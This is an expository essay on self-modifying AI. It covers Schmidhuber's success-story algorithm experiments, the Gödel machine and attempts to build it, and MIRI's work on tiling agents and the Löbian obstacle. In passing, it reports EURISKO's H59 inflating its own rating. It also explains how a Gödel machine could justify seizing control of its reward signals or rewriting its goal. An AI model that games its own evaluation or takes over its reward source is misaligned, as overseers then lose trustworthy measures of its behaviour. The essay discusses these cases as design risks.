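The second learner, the agent with the editable table of probabilities, had to compute a formula from numbers placed in its memory. An answer within 0.0001 of the right one earned one point, and any other answer earned nothing. The researchers started with x + y and gradually moved on to x + y − z, then (x + y − z)², (x + y − z)⁴ and finally (x + y − z)⁸. They made harder formulas more common whenever the agent's reward was rising fast enough.

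After about 100 million trials, the agent could compute the last formula almost perfectly. Its most probable program subtracted y from z, subtracted the result from x, squared this new result three times in a row and jumped back to the start. By then the agent had executed about 500,000 self-modifications, of which only about 200 were still in effect.

Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10^17 trials, a billion times as many as the agent used. That comparison favors the agent, because random search starts with the hardest formula, while the agent had a series of easier ones to build on. The researchers say this gradual increase in difficulty helped. Comparing the agent with a fixed learning rule given the same series of formulas would have been a better test of self-modification, but they don't report that comparison.

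The researchers looked for signs that the agent was improving how it learned. The agent became much more likely to use IncProb soon after it started, and used it far less near the end, when it had little left to learn. This fits the idea that it had learned when to learn. But the researchers found it "quite difficult" to work out how far the agent was using self-modifications to learn better self-modification, and they say their plot of its IncProb use gives only a vague idea.

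The most ambitious experiment put two such agents into a space of 600 by 500 pixels, with obstacles, two keys and two doors. Each agent could see at most 50 pixels ahead. Agent A had to find its key and open the first door, which let agent B through. B then had to find a second key and open the second door, which cleared the way to the goal. Neither agent got any reward until one of them touched the goal. The agent that touched it received 5 points and the other received 3, so they had reason both to cooperate and to compete.

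At first, the agents stumbled on the goal about once every 300,000 steps. Within 130,000 trials, or about a billion steps, the average had fallen to about 5,000 steps, taken over four simulations. Several versions of Q-learning could not solve the task. In his 2017 slides, Schmidhuber attributes the drop to recursive self-modification alone, and the agents indeed had no other way of changing their policies. But they started with some well-chosen instructions, including ones for turning relative to a key, a door or the goal. The 1997 article compares the agents only with Q-learning, so it doesn't show how much of their success came from the undo rule and how much from these instructions.

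For the mid-1990s these were demanding tasks. In his 2020 overview, Schmidhuber notes that computing was about 100,000 times more expensive then.

### A guarantee about the past

After every evaluation, the agent's average reward rate since each surviving checkpoint is higher than its rate since the previous one. This holds in any environment, even if the agent can observe very little of it. An agent also meets the condition trivially if it has never changed itself or has just undone all its changes.

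A higher reward rate after a change doesn't show that the change caused it. An agent that gathers fruit could keep a useless change because its reward rose when the trees ripened, or undo an excellent one because its reward fell in winter. A coding agent can avoid this problem by running its old and new versions on the same benchmark, but an agent with only one life never sees how it would have fared without the change. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent has to generalise from "a single experience", the reward per unit of time since the change.

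The algorithm does not guarantee that changes that have survived so far will remain useful. The agent assumes they will until the next evaluation. Any increase in the reward rate is enough to keep a change, so the algorithm does not look for the best one available. The researchers say that it may never find the best policy, that reward need not rise in every interval, and that they cannot predict how fast the agent will improve. They add that Q-learning is not guaranteed to find the best policy in a finite time either.

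The stack also limits which changes the agent can undo. The agent must keep or undo all the changes between two checkpoints together, so it can lose a good change along with a bad one. Nor can it remove an old change and keep the newer ones. If an early change has become harmful but the agent has since found a way to compensate, the latest group of changes still passes the test and the early change stays.

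### Noise and changing environments

Chance can mislead a rule like this. Suppose an agent earns a point on 20% of its steps, and a change raises this to 22%. If the agent compares 100 steps before the change with 100 steps after, it will see no improvement about 40% of the time. With 10,000 steps on each side, this will almost never happen. Waiting longer helps much less with changes that have no effect. These pass their first test about half the time because the rule doesn't require a minimum gain, although later tests remove many of them.

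Schmidhuber's answer is that the agent can learn how long to wait. In *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, Schmidhuber (2011) writes that the algorithm "automatically learns to extend self-evaluations until the collected reward statistics are reliable". EndSelfMod lets the policy choose how many rewards to wait for, and a policy that chooses badly should earn less in the long run. But the detailed experiments of 1997 barely test this learning, because the maze learner evaluated itself after every search and the researchers fixed the interval at five rewards in the formula task.

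Letting the policy choose also has a drawback, because a harmful change stays in place while the agent waits. The wait ends only after a certain number of non-zero rewards, so a change that cuts off reward altogether also postpones its own removal. The lower limit on probabilities makes this less dangerous, since the agent can still stumble on a reward by taking an unlikely action. The time the agent loses in the meantime will count against the change when it is evaluated.

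Schmidhuber and colleagues are more open about the algorithm's limits in changing environments. If reward keeps falling whatever the agent does, the algorithm will undo good and bad changes alike, and they accept that it "does not make much sense" in such an environment. It needs a world where lasting improvement is possible and where what the agent learns from one task helps with the next. They point out that this is a special case, because two tasks picked at random from all possible tasks almost never have anything in common. But they think our universe is regular enough to contain many sequences of tasks in which earlier learning helps later.

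Other learning agents make an environment harder to learn in, because they keep getting better. Zhao and Schmidhuber had tried such an environment in 1996, with three learning agents that chased one another. Each was both predator and prey, gaining a point when it caught its target and losing one when another agent caught it. Each agent's stack of surviving changes still grew. The researchers' explanation is that each agent lost many points during its life and kept finding changes that reduced its losses.

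This result shows how weak the condition can be. The three agents' rewards always added up to zero, so they could not all have been earning reward faster than before over any period they shared. Each could still have a success story, because each measured its progress from its own checkpoints, which could fall just after its own bad spells. The agents may well have become better at chasing and escaping, as the researchers say, but the growing stacks alone are not enough to establish that.

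Few researchers followed up on the algorithm. In 2011, Schmidhuber called it "a very simple but general method waiting to be re-discovered". Bossens (2020) took it up in a doctoral thesis, using a self-modifying policy that could also alter the neural network through which the agent perceives its surroundings. The thesis includes a lifelong version of the algorithm and a proof that this version satisfies its own form of the success-story condition.

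By then Schmidhuber had long been working on a stricter rule. He was dissatisfied that, as he wrote in 2020, the statistical evidence for a self-modification could grow over an agent's life without ever guaranteeing that the modification was optimal. This led him to the Gödel machine of 2003, which changes its code only after proving that the change is useful.

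## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that rewriting now will bring more expected utility than leaving the software alone and continuing to search. He named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. Schmidhuber published further versions of the design until 2009.

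The machine finds its proofs with search methods from older work. Those methods also came with proofs of optimality, though of weaker kinds.

### Older kinds of optimality

The maze learner of 1997 used Levin search, which gives each program time in proportion to its probability. If there are K possible instructions, a program w of length l can have the probability P(w) = K^(−l). In phase i, the search runs every program whose probability is at least 2^(−i) for at most 2^i · P(w) steps.

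Suppose there are eight instructions, and a five-instruction program solves the problem in 1,000 steps. Its probability is 1/32,768, so phase 25 is the first to give it enough time (1,024 steps). Phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total, because the probabilities add up to no more than one. The search therefore succeeds within about 67 million steps, about 67,000 times as long as the program itself takes. If the same program needs a million steps on a harder version of the problem, the search still takes less than 70,000 times as long.

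As problems get harder, the search time grows no faster than the best program's running time, apart from a constant factor. Schmidhuber calls such a search "O()-optimal", after the notation computer scientists use for comparisons that ignore constant factors. The factor can be enormous. A program of 3,322 bits, or about 415 bytes, has a probability of roughly 10^(−1000), and Schmidhuber considers factors far above 10^1000 typical. Levin search also works only on problems whose solutions are quick to check.

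Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, extends Levin search to a sequence of problems. Whenever OOPS solves one, it freezes the successful program, so later programs can call it or edit a copy but cannot change the original. On the next problem, OOPS spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recently frozen one and half on fresh programs. A program's early instructions can change the probabilities of later ones, so OOPS also searches for better ways to search.

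Schmidhuber tried OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that shows why reuse can help so much. Moving a tower of n discs from one peg to another takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 discs, so trying out sequences of moves is hopeless at that size. But a short program that calls itself can solve the puzzle for every n. Once a search has found this program on small towers, the same program solves taller ones without further search.

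OOPS is optimal relative to its starting probabilities. A solver is *n-bias-optimal* if, in any total time T, it solves every problem that has a solution program p needing at most P(p) · T/n steps, where P(p) is the program's starting probability. If a solution program has a probability of 1/1,000 and needs 100 steps, a solver with n = 1 must solve the problem within 100,000 steps. OOPS is essentially 8-bias-optimal, so it may take 800,000. This guarantee has no hidden constant, but it is of little use if the starting probabilities are bad.

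Marcus Hutter, who worked on one of Schmidhuber's research grants, published a third method, HSEARCH, in 2002. It requires a formal specification of a function f, such as the function that breaks an integer into its prime factors. HSEARCH goes through all proofs in order of length, looking for programs that provably compute f for every input within some provable time limit. Meanwhile, it spends most of its time running whichever program has the best limit so far for the input x. As Schmidhuber summarises Hutter's result, the total time satisfies

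time(x) ≤ (1 + ε) · t(x) + c

where t(x) is the time of the fastest program that provably computes f, ε is any small positive number, and c depends on f but not on x. With ε = 0.1, a calculation that takes the best program an hour takes HSEARCH 66 minutes plus c. Because c includes the time to search through all those proofs, it may be enormous.

Levin search and HSEARCH cannot remove this overhead, because the programs they find cannot alter the search procedure. Schmidhuber therefore included the search procedure in the code that the machine may rewrite. He also used a utility function that counts every computation step, so it heavily penalizes a slowdown by a factor of 10^1000.

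### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine has a single life of T steps, like the agents of the success-story algorithm. Its initial software includes a problem solver that interacts with the environment and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The solver can be poor, and *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, a shorter 2005 paper by Schmidhuber, gives Q-learning as an example.

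The usual utility function is the expected sum of all rewards from now to the end of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is everything in the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each step, and μ is the probability distribution that governs the environment. The machine does not need μ itself, only a set of distributions that contains it. The formula has no discount factor. Designers can choose another formula, such as one for the worst case instead of the average, as long as they can write it in the machine's formal language.

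The proof searcher starts with axioms of six kinds:

| Axioms | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | how memory changes from one step to the next | the instruction pointer goes up by one unless a jump is due |
| Reward | the costs of computing and acting, and the value of inputs | the input 11 adds 3 to the total reward |
| Environment | how inputs depend on earlier outputs | the world follows some computable probability distribution |
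| Mathematics | arithmetic, probability theory, strings of bits | the rules for calculating expected values |
| Initial state | the software in memory at the first step | bits 7 to 9 are 010 |
| Utility | the goal | the formula for u above |

The initial software includes these axioms, so it has to contain a description of itself. This description can fit in finite space, without needing an endless series of descriptions of descriptions, by using a technique programmers have long known for writing a program that prints its own source code. The program stores most of its code once as data and uses that data twice.

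A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule of logic. HSEARCH tries proofs in order of length, so its search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead applies Levin search to *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. This finds long but repetitive proofs much sooner. For instance, a loop of a dozen instructions might write a proof that works through 10,000 similar cases.

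Proof techniques can change the proof only through a handful of special instructions, such as one that adds an axiom and one that applies a rule of logic to two earlier statements. A badly written technique therefore wastes time but cannot produce an invalid proof. Another instruction reads part of the machine's memory and adds its contents to the proof as a fact, along with the time they were read. This lets the machine reason from what it has observed, which is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. The instruction must reject any part of memory that would change while being read.

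A proof technique can also write a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. The searcher then needs a proof of the *target theorem* for some future time t₁:

u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)) > u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁))

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. Setting it to 1 means running switchprog at t₁, and leaving it at 0 means keeping the current software, including the search for other rewrites. If a proof ends with this inequality, a checking routine checks that t₁ has not passed, sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ and hands control to switchprog. Switchprog can overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher and the checking routine. It cannot overwrite hardware such as the clock and the input register. A Gödel machine therefore has no permanently protected software, unlike EURISKO, which had a protected layer of code, and the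 success-story algorithm, which had a fixed top level.

### A toy rewrite

Schmidhuber imagines a simple world in which pressing a lever repeatedly earns the most reward, and a Gödel machine that starts with AIXI(t,l), a very general agent designed by Hutter. Before doing anything else, this agent examines every proof up to a chosen length of L bits. This takes on the order of L · 2^L steps, or about 10^32 for L = 100.

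Suppose, with much kinder numbers, that the machine lives for 1,000,000 steps and that its initial solver spends the first 600,000 preparing. Pressing the lever takes one step and earns one point, and nothing earns more. At about step 10,000 the searcher writes a candidate that replaces all the software with a loop that presses the lever. It then proves the following:

1. No step can earn more than one point. This follows from the reward and environment axioms.
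2. If the candidate starts at step 10,100, it needs 50 steps to overwrite the software and then earns one point in each of the remaining 989,850 steps. This follows from the hardware axioms and the candidate's code.
3. Without the switch, the machine earns nothing until another rewrite takes effect or the preparation ends. Finding, checking and carrying out another rewrite takes at least 200 steps, so the machine can earn at most 989,700 points. This follows from the description of the initial software.
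4. Since 989,850 is greater than 989,700, switching at step 10,100 has the higher utility.

The last line is the target theorem with t₁ = 10,100, so the machine switches. The proof needed only an upper limit on what the machine would have earned by carrying on, not the exact amount. Schmidhuber makes the same point with a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. If making the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's life, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the utility of either switching or carrying on.

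Once the machine has deleted its own proof searcher, it will never improve again. Schmidhuber accepts this result, observing that in certain "uninteresting environments" a machine maximises its reward by becoming dumb. In most cases he expects the machine to keep searching for proofs and to speed up parts of the search.

Suppose the candidate presses a different lever, worth half a point, and deletes the searcher. It would earn 494,925 points. The initial solver on its own would earn 400,000, so a rule that compared the candidate only with that solver would accept it. But if the search is certain to find the one-point loop by step 20,000, continuing to search is worth about 980,000 points. The target theorem is then false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. A candidate that pressed the half-point lever while the search continued might still pass, because the machine would earn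 points as it searched.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's main theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the utility function can be written formally and that the axioms are consistent (no contradiction follows from them). Under these assumptions, whenever the machine makes a rewrite after proving a target theorem, starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another.

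The proof is short. At t₁ the machine either runs the present candidate or carries on, and carrying on includes every other candidate that the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of those were better, the right-hand side of the target theorem would be at least as large as the left, so the theorem would be false and the machine could not have proved it. The machine therefore cannot adopt a small improvement when waiting for a larger one would have been better.

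Such a rewrite is "globally optimal" in Schmidhuber's sense, which is relative to the machine's utility function, axioms, remaining time and memory, and current proof searcher. The rewrite need not produce the best possible program, or even a good one. If the searcher would never find the one-point loop in the machine's lifetime, a rewrite to the half-point loop could be globally optimal. A machine with a better searcher might have to reject the same rewrite.

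For the guarantee to apply to the real world, the axioms must also be true, not just consistent. Consistent axioms can describe a lever that does not exist. The machine would then prove that pressing the lever is worthwhile, but the theorem would hold only in the world the axioms describe.

The theorem follows almost immediately from the target theorem, since Schmidhuber built the comparison with all later rewrites into the acceptance rule. The hard part is finding the proof, because the proof searcher must establish an upper limit on everything the present software might achieve, including through rewrites nobody has thought of yet. This was easy in the lever world because no step could earn more than a point, but few real tasks have a limit that the machine can reach so quickly.

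The same comparison covers the future effects of a rewrite. If a rewrite would install a careless acceptance rule that later ruined the machine, its expected utility would reflect the damage, and the machine would find no proof that the rewrite was better. Schmidhuber says this collapses all the levels of learning to learn into one. In 1987 he had wanted a single system that could work on itself at every level, and here a single proof has to cover all the later changes that a rewrite makes possible. But the machine may have to reason about proofs that its rewritten searcher will find, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this difficult.

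Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version of the rule that replaces "higher" with "at least as high". He illustrates it with a robot that has an empty fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. The robot has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should leave now and settle the details on the way. Small, urgent rewrites like this are often easier to justify than complete ones.

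### An optimal rule in a machine that is not optimal

A Gödel machine can start with a solver that makes bad decisions. Schmidhuber notes that even its first proof searcher, though O()-optimal, is "not necessarily optimal" by the machine's own utility function. Only the choice between rewriting and waiting is guaranteed to be optimal by that function, and only when the machine has a proof. Between rewrites, the machine may still perform badly. A poor solver leaves plenty of room for provable improvements, while an agent that already made the best possible choices would gain nothing from rewriting itself.

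Schmidhuber writes that the success-story algorithm "does not necessarily encourage provably optimal" changes. It keeps any change followed by faster reward, even if waiting would have led to a much better change. He finds similar drawbacks in EURISKO, in his own programs that breed other programs, and in networks that learn to learn by gradient descent. Any of these could still serve as a Gödel machine's initial solver.

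Proof has a further advantage for an agent with only one life. Testing a program over the rest of that life would leave no time to try another, because after the first test, as Schmidhuber writes, "life would be over". Checking a proof about the program's behaviour over the same period takes far less time.

A machine may also prove that it should gather evidence. If the environment is partly unknown, an experiment can have higher expected utility than carrying on as before, even if the result shows that the old behaviour was best. Other rewrites could change how the machine divides its time between solving problems and searching for proofs, or add proven theorems to the axioms so that later proofs are shorter. Schmidhuber also considers a machine with a 100-year life that spends ten years building faster hardware. If the machine earned no reward in that time, the new hardware would have to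 bring in reward more than 11% faster to be worth building.

### Changing the utility function

Because a Gödel machine can rewrite all of its own code, it could in principle install a utility function that awards a million points for doing nothing, much as EURISKO's H59 inflated its own rating. Schmidhuber guards against this by having the target theorem compare both options under the *present* utility function. In the lever world, a machine that did nothing would press no levers, so the rewrite would be worth zero points under that function.

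Bas Steunebrink, then a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked out with him how to specify this precisely. Their paper, *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), a volume edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks. When the machine evaluates one of its possible future states, it uses that state's model of the environment, because a good machine will have learned more by then. But it uses the utility and reward functions from its current state. If it took them from the future state, it could rewrite its goal arbitrarily, and the theorem would fail.

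The machine can still make some changes to its utility function. For example, it might prove that a shorter formula ranks all its options in the same order as the present one. Replacing the old formula would save computing time, so the change would score higher under the old function than keeping the formula.

The safeguard preserves whatever people wrote, including their mistakes. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will tend towards a poor program. For example, the usual function adds up reward signals that arrive as inputs. If the machine could prove that taking control of the source of those signals would raise their sum, the target theorem would justify a rewrite that did so, even with the utility function unchanged.

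### What the machine cannot prove

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with a clear list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. So even a machine with unlimited time must pass over some useful rewrites because it cannot prove that they are useful. Schmidhuber admits that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove any target theorem. It would then never replace its initial solver, and would waste part of its time searching for proofs.

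Rice's theorem says that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. To the objection that a Gödel machine could therefore never prove anything interesting, Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, while a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. This is a fair reply, since computer scientists have proved many things about particular programs, such as how many comparisons a sorting method needs. But his reply doesn't establish how many rewrites of a large, messy program have proofs that a machine could find.

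He also argues that these limits should not worry us, because if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people do a lot without proofs. Engineers who replace a sorting routine, for example, usually test the new one on some cases and install it if it works.

A Gödel machine can make some use of test results, because its proofs can be about probabilities. Suppose a new sorting routine has passed 200 tests out of 200. If the axioms treat the lists as independent draws from the same source, and all failure rates as equally likely before testing, the expected failure rate is 1 in 202. The machine may then be able to prove that the new routine's greater speed outweighs its occasional failures. The proof is about an average, so the routine could still fail on the next list. It also assumes that future lists will resemble past ones, which the test results cannot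 establish. A machine with suitable axioms could therefore accept many of the changes that engineers accept, but with no more certainty about the world than they have.

The time needed to find proofs is a more practical obstacle. Suppose proof techniques are written with 64 possible instructions, and the shortest technique that proves a useful target theorem is 20 instructions long. Levin search may need about 10^36 steps to reach it, or about 40 billion billion years at a billion steps per second. If a well-chosen extra axiom shortened the technique to eight instructions, the search would take just over three days. Schmidhuber therefore ends his paper by asking which generally useful theorems designers should supply as axioms. The machine could also speed up its own proof searcher, but the slow searcher would first have to find a proof that the change is useful.

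Schmidhuber specifies the Gödel machine's proof searcher in a few lines, and it only has to prove which of two utilities is higher. He leaves open whether it would find anything in a reasonable time. Michael Zhang, a PhD student at Toronto, writes that assuming a searcher that can compute expected utility "almost feels like cheating". He reasons that if a Gödel machine would solve the problem of general intelligence, building one must be at least as hard as solving that problem, and that the difficulty lies in the searcher. He is right about where the difficulty lies, but Schmidhuber does not simply assume the searcher.

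For the axioms about the world, designers may assume only that the environment follows some computable distribution, which is fairly safe but gives the machine little to reason from. Or they may assume that the current input always reveals the complete state of the environment, or that the environment is entirely predictable. These assumptions make proofs easier to find but are more likely to be false. A machine that relied on a false assumption might delete a part of itself that it later needed, and the design doesn't require it to keep a copy.

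Even the hardware axioms are idealised, since real memory chips sometimes make errors. Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine should treat its own hardware as probabilistic. Its theorems would then be true only with some probability, and the checking procedure would have to account for this.

### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber wrote in 2011 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet built a full Gödel machine. They were trying to build one and had found the original specification awkward to implement. It defined utility as the sum of rewards over future time steps, but a program has no direct access to a list of those steps. The target theorem referred to the switchbit without showing how that bit was connected to the rewrite. The specification also didn't make clear how the machine's memory should represent the environment, its probabilities, the rewards and the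 length of the machine's life.

They solved these problems with *continuations*, a standard idea in programming languages such as Scheme. A continuation represents what a program is going to do next. At some moment it might be "run A, then run B, then run C or D, depending on what B returned". Utility then becomes a function of a state s and a continuation, and the machine calculates it one instruction at a time, adding any reward at each instruction. The new target theorem compares two continuations directly:

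u(s, {wait until t; run switchprog}) > u(s, {run the scheduler})

The scheduler is the code that alternates between the solver and the searcher, so the right-hand side again represents continuing as before. Both sides use the current utility function.

In this version, the machine can search in more than one way. As in the original design, it can generate theorems from the axioms and check whether one of them is the target. It can also start with a promising change, such as a standard compiler optimisation, and use a copy of its own state to simulate its future with and without that change until the comparison is settled or time runs out. This method avoids a blind search through proofs, but simulating the rest of the machine's run can take as long as the run itself, so this method helps only when a small part of the simulation is enough to decide.

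Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also describe "gödelizing" an existing program, which means adding a proof searcher that runs alongside it. They call the procedure "always harmless" because, if the searcher takes half the processing time, a computer twice as fast makes up for the loss. With the faster computer, the procedure is harmless until the first rewrite. After that, the result depends on the axioms and the utility function.

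For the Gödel machine, they built a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) and a language in which running code can inspect and change itself. They also noted a simpler but slower alternative that used existing tools. A programmer can write an interpreter for Scheme in Scheme, run a second interpreter inside the first, and run the Gödel machine inside the second. This gives the Gödel machine complete access to its own workings. They discussed nested interpreters again in a longer 2012 chapter.

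The machine was still unfinished the following year, when Steunebrink called the implementation "ongoing work" in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He considered one part of the problem solved, namely letting a program inspect itself at any time. His system, Sleight, divides its work into tiny blocks and can interrupt itself between any two of them, which gives it about 50 million opportunities per second on an ordinary desktop computer. A process in Sleight can easily cripple itself, but it cannot crash the virtual machine.

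Earlier languages of this kind were based on the idea of an endless tower of interpreters, each running the one below. Sleight needs only one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, which Steunebrink calls a "reflective bungalow". Schmidhuber had similarly combined his levels of learning into one in 1987.

The reasoning was less advanced than the self-inspection. Steunebrink was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs, so that a program running on it could prove things about them. Ordinary theorem provers are designed on the assumption that the data they reason about stays the same while they run. In a Gödel machine, that data includes the prover's own changing state, and Steunebrink was curious to see how well existing provers would handle this. He said Löb's theorem might be another obstacle. Neither the 2011 paper nor the interview describes a machine that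 proved a target theorem and rewrote itself.

Steunebrink doubted that anyone could program a Gödel machine and then just wait for it to transform the world. He thought researchers might have to raise AI systems more the way parents raise children, by spending a lot of time with them, testing them occasionally and correcting them if necessary. He said he was "hedging" by also working on AERA, a system meant to grow gradually from experience.

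### The 2026 claim about introspective programs

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) relate the Gödel machine to language models. They start from an argument by the mathematician John von Neumann that machines below some level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while machines above it can build others at least as complex as themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improvement, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own operation and use the simulation to decide what to change. They call this ability introspection.

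Zhang and colleagues base their formal argument on Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that for any computable procedure that takes a program's code as input, there is a program that applies the procedure to its own code. They use the theorem to construct programs that simulate themselves inside an embedded virtual machine and then modify themselves. They claim to prove that these programs are equivalent to Gödel machines in the rewrites they make, so the guarantee of global optimality carries over. They also claim that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement, which is consistent with the fact that a Gödel machine must pass over some useful changes.

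The claim of equivalence covers these formal programs but not today's language models. Zhang and colleagues find that current models show only "quasi-introspection", such as some ability to monitor themselves. To modify itself completely, a language model would need an adequate description of its own weights and of the mechanism that runs them, though not necessarily a copy of every number. They found no evidence that any current model has such a description, and they suggest that models' incomplete access to themselves and limited depth of computation may be among the reasons. They also note that practical systems named after the Gödel machine, including coding agents that rewrite their own code, use statistical tests instead of proofs.

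Complete access to itself would not be enough to give a language model the Gödel machine's guarantee. The guarantee applies only to rewrites that follow from the proof of a target theorem, so the model would also need a formal utility function, true axioms about the world and enough time to find the proof.

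## Can a proof-based machine trust its successor?

A Gödel machine that rewrites its own proof searcher has to judge the effects of proofs that the new searcher hasn't found yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff singled out this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. They asked whether a machine that acts only on what it proves can approve a successor that does the same. "Tiling" refers to a design that can do this and so repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

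Suppose controller A runs a chemical plant. It opens a valve only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that this is safe, meaning that the pressure will stay below a fixed limit. A could hand over to controller B, which uses the same axioms but finds proofs much faster. First it has to prove that everything B does will be safe, which follows from two statements:

1. B takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
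2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.

A can prove the first by reading B's code. The second is a case of *soundness*, the property of proving only true statements. The plant's engineers would accept it, since A already acts on T's theorems. But A cannot prove it from T, except for actions that T already proves safe, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

### Successors too capable to predict

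A needs the second statement because it cannot predict all of B's actions and check each one separately. B is worth building only because it will find things that A would not. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report for MIRI, point out that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and they call reasoning about a successor under this limit Vingean reflection.

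People reason this way informally. An article on the AI Alignment Forum, also titled *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to expect moves that led towards a win. Similarly, in a formal system, A may reason about "every action that B takes" but not about a specific action, such as B opening valve 3 at noon.

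Fallenstein and Soares argued that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not respect this principle. They therefore studied agents that prove things about their successors. They considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, though they did not expect real agents to rely on it entirely.

### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "T proves φ". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that the following holds for any theory T with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

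If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In words, T can prove that a proof of φ would be correct only if it can already prove φ. The argument uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, built by Gödel's method so that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T can reason as follows:

1. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, because checking a proof is a routine calculation.
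3. Combining these two results, T proves φ. So □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption, □φ → φ. So □ψ → φ.
5. Line 4 is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
6. T can check that proof, which gives □ψ. With line 4, this gives φ.

Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. If T proved its own soundness for every statement, it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove its own soundness in general. Likewise, if T contained the second statement as an axiom for every valve, it would prove that opening any valve is safe, including one that would blow up the plant.

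T may still be perfectly sound. Its soundness just isn't among the things it can prove.

The proof needs only a few ordinary rules of reasoning and a sentence that refers to itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow such sentences, and offers two alternatives that avoid the problem.

Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for searches that stop at proofs of length k. Roughly, if a system can prove, for all large k, that a statement is true whenever it has a proof of length at most k, then such a proof exists once k is large enough. This result can help programs cooperate. If a program cooperates only when it finds a short enough proof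 that its opponent will cooperate, two copies that meet will each find such a proof and cooperate.

For any given proof length, A could check that no proof B might write leads to an unsafe action, but A would then be doing all of B's work in advance.

### Three generations

A stronger theory can prove the soundness of a weaker one. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus axioms that whatever T₁ proves is true.

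| Controller | Theory | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | T₂ | B, which uses T₁ |
| B | T₁ | C, which uses T₀ |
| C | T₀ | none that uses T₀ |

B acts only after proving in T₁ that the action is safe. A's theory includes the axiom that T₁'s theorems are true, so A can conclude that everything B does will be safe. If B later builds C, that is one of B's actions, so A's proof covers it too, even if A never considered C.

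C can run the plant indefinitely, but it cannot use the same argument for a successor D with the theory T₀. It could approve a D that used only the axioms of ordinary arithmetic, because ZFC proves that those are sound. Such a D might be much faster than C but unable to prove some things that C could. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give an example that starts at T₇ and allows seven rewrites. They do not consider this solution satisfactory. A machine meant to improve itself thousands of times would need a chain of theories just as long, and its designers would have to fix the number of rewrites in advance.

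Fallenstein had found a better sequence in 2013. It consists of infinitely many sound theories, and each can prove that the next one's theorems are true if they have the form "every number has property P", where a computer can check P for any given number. "The pressure is below the limit at every step" has this form if the plant is computable, and so does a comparison of total discounted utility if the utilities and discount factors are computable. "Somebody will press the button eventually" does not. With goals of this form, the machine can justify an endless series of rewrites.

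### The procrastination paradox

That last kind of goal shows why simply giving the machine more trust in its successors is dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed at some point. At each step it can press the button or leave everything unchanged. It reasons that if it does nothing, its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so doing nothing is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

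An agent that uses ZFC cannot complete this argument because it cannot prove that its next version's theorems are true, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that any solution to the Löbian obstacle must avoid reintroducing this paradox.

### Ways round the obstacle

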